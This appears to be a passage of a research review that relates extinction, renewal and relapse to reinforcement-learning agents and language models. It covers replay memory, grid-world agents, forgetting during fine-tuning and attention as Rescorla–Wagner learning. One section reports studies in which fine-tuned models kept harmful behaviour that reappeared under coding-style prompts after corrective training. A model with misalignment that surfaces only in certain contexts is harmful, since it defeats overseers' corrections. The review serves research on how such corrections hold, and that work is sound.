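Kappel and Cheng conclude that this remapping is the mechanism of renewal, but two of their results fit that conclusion less well. When the two lights differed only slightly, the agent showed renewal even though its maps overlapped heavily. Kappel and Cheng attribute this mismatch to their measure, which averages over many units and can hide large changes in a few. When the agent trained only on its last five trials, a large change of light still altered the map, but the old behaviour did not return. This suggests that a separate map is not enough for renewal if the network no longer trains on the rewards it once received there.

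The agent showed no renewal when the light stayed the same throughout. Neither experiment tested a long delay, but replay might also help explain spontaneous recovery. Walther and colleagues cite a model by Ludvig and colleagues that added replay to the Rescorla–Wagner rule and reproduced that effect.

### Old experience after an unmarked change

Replay preserves a separate value only if the agent can distinguish the old situation from the new one. If the input looks the same, replay can slow adaptation. Haomin Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found this by comparing a deep Q-network with Disco103, a reinforcement-learning rule discovered by computer search. Both learned a simple game of catch. Halfway through, Luo reversed the effects of the actions, so moves that used to succeed now failed.

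The table shows Disco103's lead over the Q-network on a measure of performance over the whole period after the switch.

| Q-network's replay memory | Disco103's lead |
|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | +0.52 |
| 28,672 steps, to match Disco103 | −0.09 |
| 100,000 steps, emptied at the switch | −0.32 |

With its usual large memory, the Q-network seemed much worse at adapting than Disco103, but it did better than Disco103 when Luo emptied the memory at the switch. The agents had taken 87,000 steps by then, so old experiences outnumbered new ones in the large memory for the next 50,000 steps, and the Q-network trained mostly on the old version of the game.

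Luo reversed the actions only once, so the experiment measures adaptation rather than relapse. This experiment and the maze experiments together suggest that emptying the memory when a payoff ends would speed up extinction and reduce later renewal.

### Routes that the agent no longer takes

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2027) altered the rewards in small grid worlds to produce behaviour resembling psychological disorders, then removed the alterations and continued training the agents.

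In the model of addiction, one tile gave a bonus on every visit, and agents gave up their goal to stay on that tile. In the model of post-traumatic stress, a tile on the short route to the goal gave a shock, and agents learned to take a long detour. In the model of anxiety, agents lost reward whenever they could see a threat. They gave up a valuable goal at the end of a lava-lined corridor for a less valuable one they could reach safely.

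| Measure | Alteration kept | Alteration removed | After graded exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the bonus tile | 0.68 | 0.00 | – |
| Choice of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Choice of the goal behind the lava | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The agents on the bonus tile kept visiting it and learned that it no longer gave a reward. Most of the avoidant agents never returned to the route they had learned to avoid, so they couldn't learn that the shock or penalty was gone. Adding a reward to the avoided route didn't help, because the agents never went there to collect it. Prasad instead penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. The agents tried the avoided route and kept using it afterwards.

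These results support the prediction that an agent can act on an outdated value for a state as long as it avoids that state. The support is slightly indirect, because the agents used PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions without storing a value for each one. The figures for removing the alteration also come from only five agents per condition, so a score of 0.20 could mean that one agent recovered completely and four did not recover at all.

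The bonus-tile experiment shows extinction, but it doesn't show whether the agents would have relearned the habit unusually fast. A test of savings would need to compare them with agents that already know how to reach the goal, because healthy agents with that knowledge developed the full habit in half the training that new agents needed, even though the tile had never rewarded them before.

### Relearning in neural networks

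*Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) provides more evidence on savings, using a recurrent network that learns, without rewards, to associate a cue with an outcome. After extinction, the network at first relearned the original pair faster than it learned to associate the same cue with a new outcome, though the new pair later caught up.

Yilin Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied how long such an advantage might last. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned the networks by continuing to train them on strings that used only half of the grammar's rules.

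The networks soon stopped producing strings that used the missing rules, but they could still interpret those rules in the input for orders of magnitude more training. An observer who looked only at the output would have concluded far too early that the networks had forgotten the rules.

The researchers explain the gap by two kinds of change in the weights. The new examples push some weights steadily in one direction, which changes the output. Random variation between batches also moves the weights back and forth, which gradually damages what the network no longer uses. With a learning rate of η, t steps in the same direction move a weight by about ηt, while t random steps move it by about η√t. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time needed to change the output but quadruple the time needed to lose the underlying knowledge. The results at three learning rates fit this pattern.

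A second experiment tested relearning directly. The researchers trained a small language model on English and French, then on English alone. It largely stopped producing French within 100 steps. For a while afterwards, it recovered French as soon as French text returned to the training data. Once its internal representation of French had begun to deteriorate, relearning became much slower. In open-source models for writing code, the researchers found a similar gap between the loss of a behavior and the deterioration of its internal representation only in limited cases.

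*Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a related example in speech models that learned one language and then switched to another. These models relearned the first language faster than models trained only on the second learned it. The researchers then swapped layers between the two kinds of model to find out where the advantage came from.

None of these networks lost a reward, so they don't show directly how long an instrumental value lasts. But they suggest a correction to the earlier prediction that the value of an unvisited key stays fixed. The prediction holds if the agent stores each value separately. In a neural network that keeps learning other things, the key's value may slowly change even if the agent never returns to it.

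### A form of attention that follows Rescorla–Wagner

A language model can also learn from the text in front of it while its weights stay fixed. Transformers do this through attention, which lets the model use earlier parts of a text when it processes later ones. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) proves that one variant, delta-rule linear attention, updates its memory by the same equation as the Rescorla–Wagner model:

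S ← S + βkᵀ(v − kS)

Here k is a row of numbers representing the cue, v is another representing the outcome, and β is the learning rate. The matrix S stores the associations, so kS is the outcome the memory currently predicts from the cue. The superscript T turns k into a column, so that the correction applies to that cue's associations. The term in brackets is the prediction error.

In delta-rule attention, extinction works cue by cue, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model, and it removed 97% of the learned response in Qiao's simulations. Delta-rule attention also loses savings, because extinction erases the association. A simpler linear attention, which adds each new pair to the memory without subtracting what the memory already predicts, showed no extinction because a missing outcome adds nothing.

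Qiao then looked for spontaneous recovery by adding unrelated material between extinction and the test. For a single memory of this kind, recovery is mathematically impossible if the new cues don't overlap with the old one. Larger models might behave differently, so Qiao tested 60 trained models in 20 settings. The largest average recovery in any setting was 0.29% of the original response.

An earlier version of the test seemed to show recovery of about 8% in one type of model. Part of this came from a general tendency to predict the outcome that had appeared in the text, whatever the cue. The test also placed some cues later in the text than any position the model was trained on. The apparent recovery almost disappeared when Qiao controlled for both problems. Relapse tests on other language models would need similar controls.

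These results don't carry over to most current language models, because those models use softmax attention, which has no exact equivalent among the classical learning rules. In Qiao's test, softmax attention lost half of its response after equal numbers of trials with and without the outcome. It stores every trial and averages over them, so more trials without the outcome would weaken the response further without erasing the earlier trials.

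The models were also small, with one or two layers, and their training included no examples of extinction. Training on texts in which old situations return might teach a model to revive old associations. The equation describes only what a model learns from the current text, so it doesn't predict how easily further training can remove a value stored in the weights.

### Correction in a different setting

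Developers often fine-tune a language model to correct its behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a correction holds in other settings. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which earlier work had shown can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

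After the full 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no harmful answers to a standard set of questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The harmful answers came mainly from two of the eight questions.

The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of example in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers were harmful under standard questioning, but 22.3% were harmful when the instructions resembled a coding task.

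This looks like ABA renewal, with coding as context A and ordinary chat as context B. The difference between the two experiments also resembles the effect of replay in the maze. Training on both kinds of example together trains the network to behave differently in each setting, while training on them in sequence lets the later examples overwrite more of the earlier behaviour. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in the amount and proportion of benign data.

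The resemblance to renewal has limits. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce examples, so the insecure code never earned a reward that could later stop. The chat examples also didn't show the model responding to the original coding tasks with secure code. The researchers mostly trained a different behaviour in a different setting, whereas extinction presents the original cue again. The harmful answers were a side effect of the first training, which included only examples of insecure code.

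Dubiński and colleagues cite a closer case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubiński's group also tried to make its own fine-tuning more like reinforcement learning by training models on their own outputs. The models learned to give false answers to trivia questions with an instruction that asked for them. When tested on other questions with the same instruction, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own outputs and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own outputs did not reliably help Qwen3-32B, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning would prevent the problem.

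### A key with no door

In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the language model GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a useless key. It almost always reached its goal square, and about 97% of its moves were along a shortest path. Of the rest, 75% went towards the key.

In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, rather than the 50% expected if it had no preference. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

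This is misplaced pursuit rather than failed extinction, and the model had no record of wasted trips to learn from. It may have taken the key because the instructions explained what keys and doors were, regardless of any association with games.

To turn this into an extinction experiment, the researchers could let the model open doors with the key over several episodes and keep those episodes in its prompt. They could then remove the door and count how many more times the model fetches the key. To test for renewal, they could change the grid's appearance when they remove the door, then later change it back.
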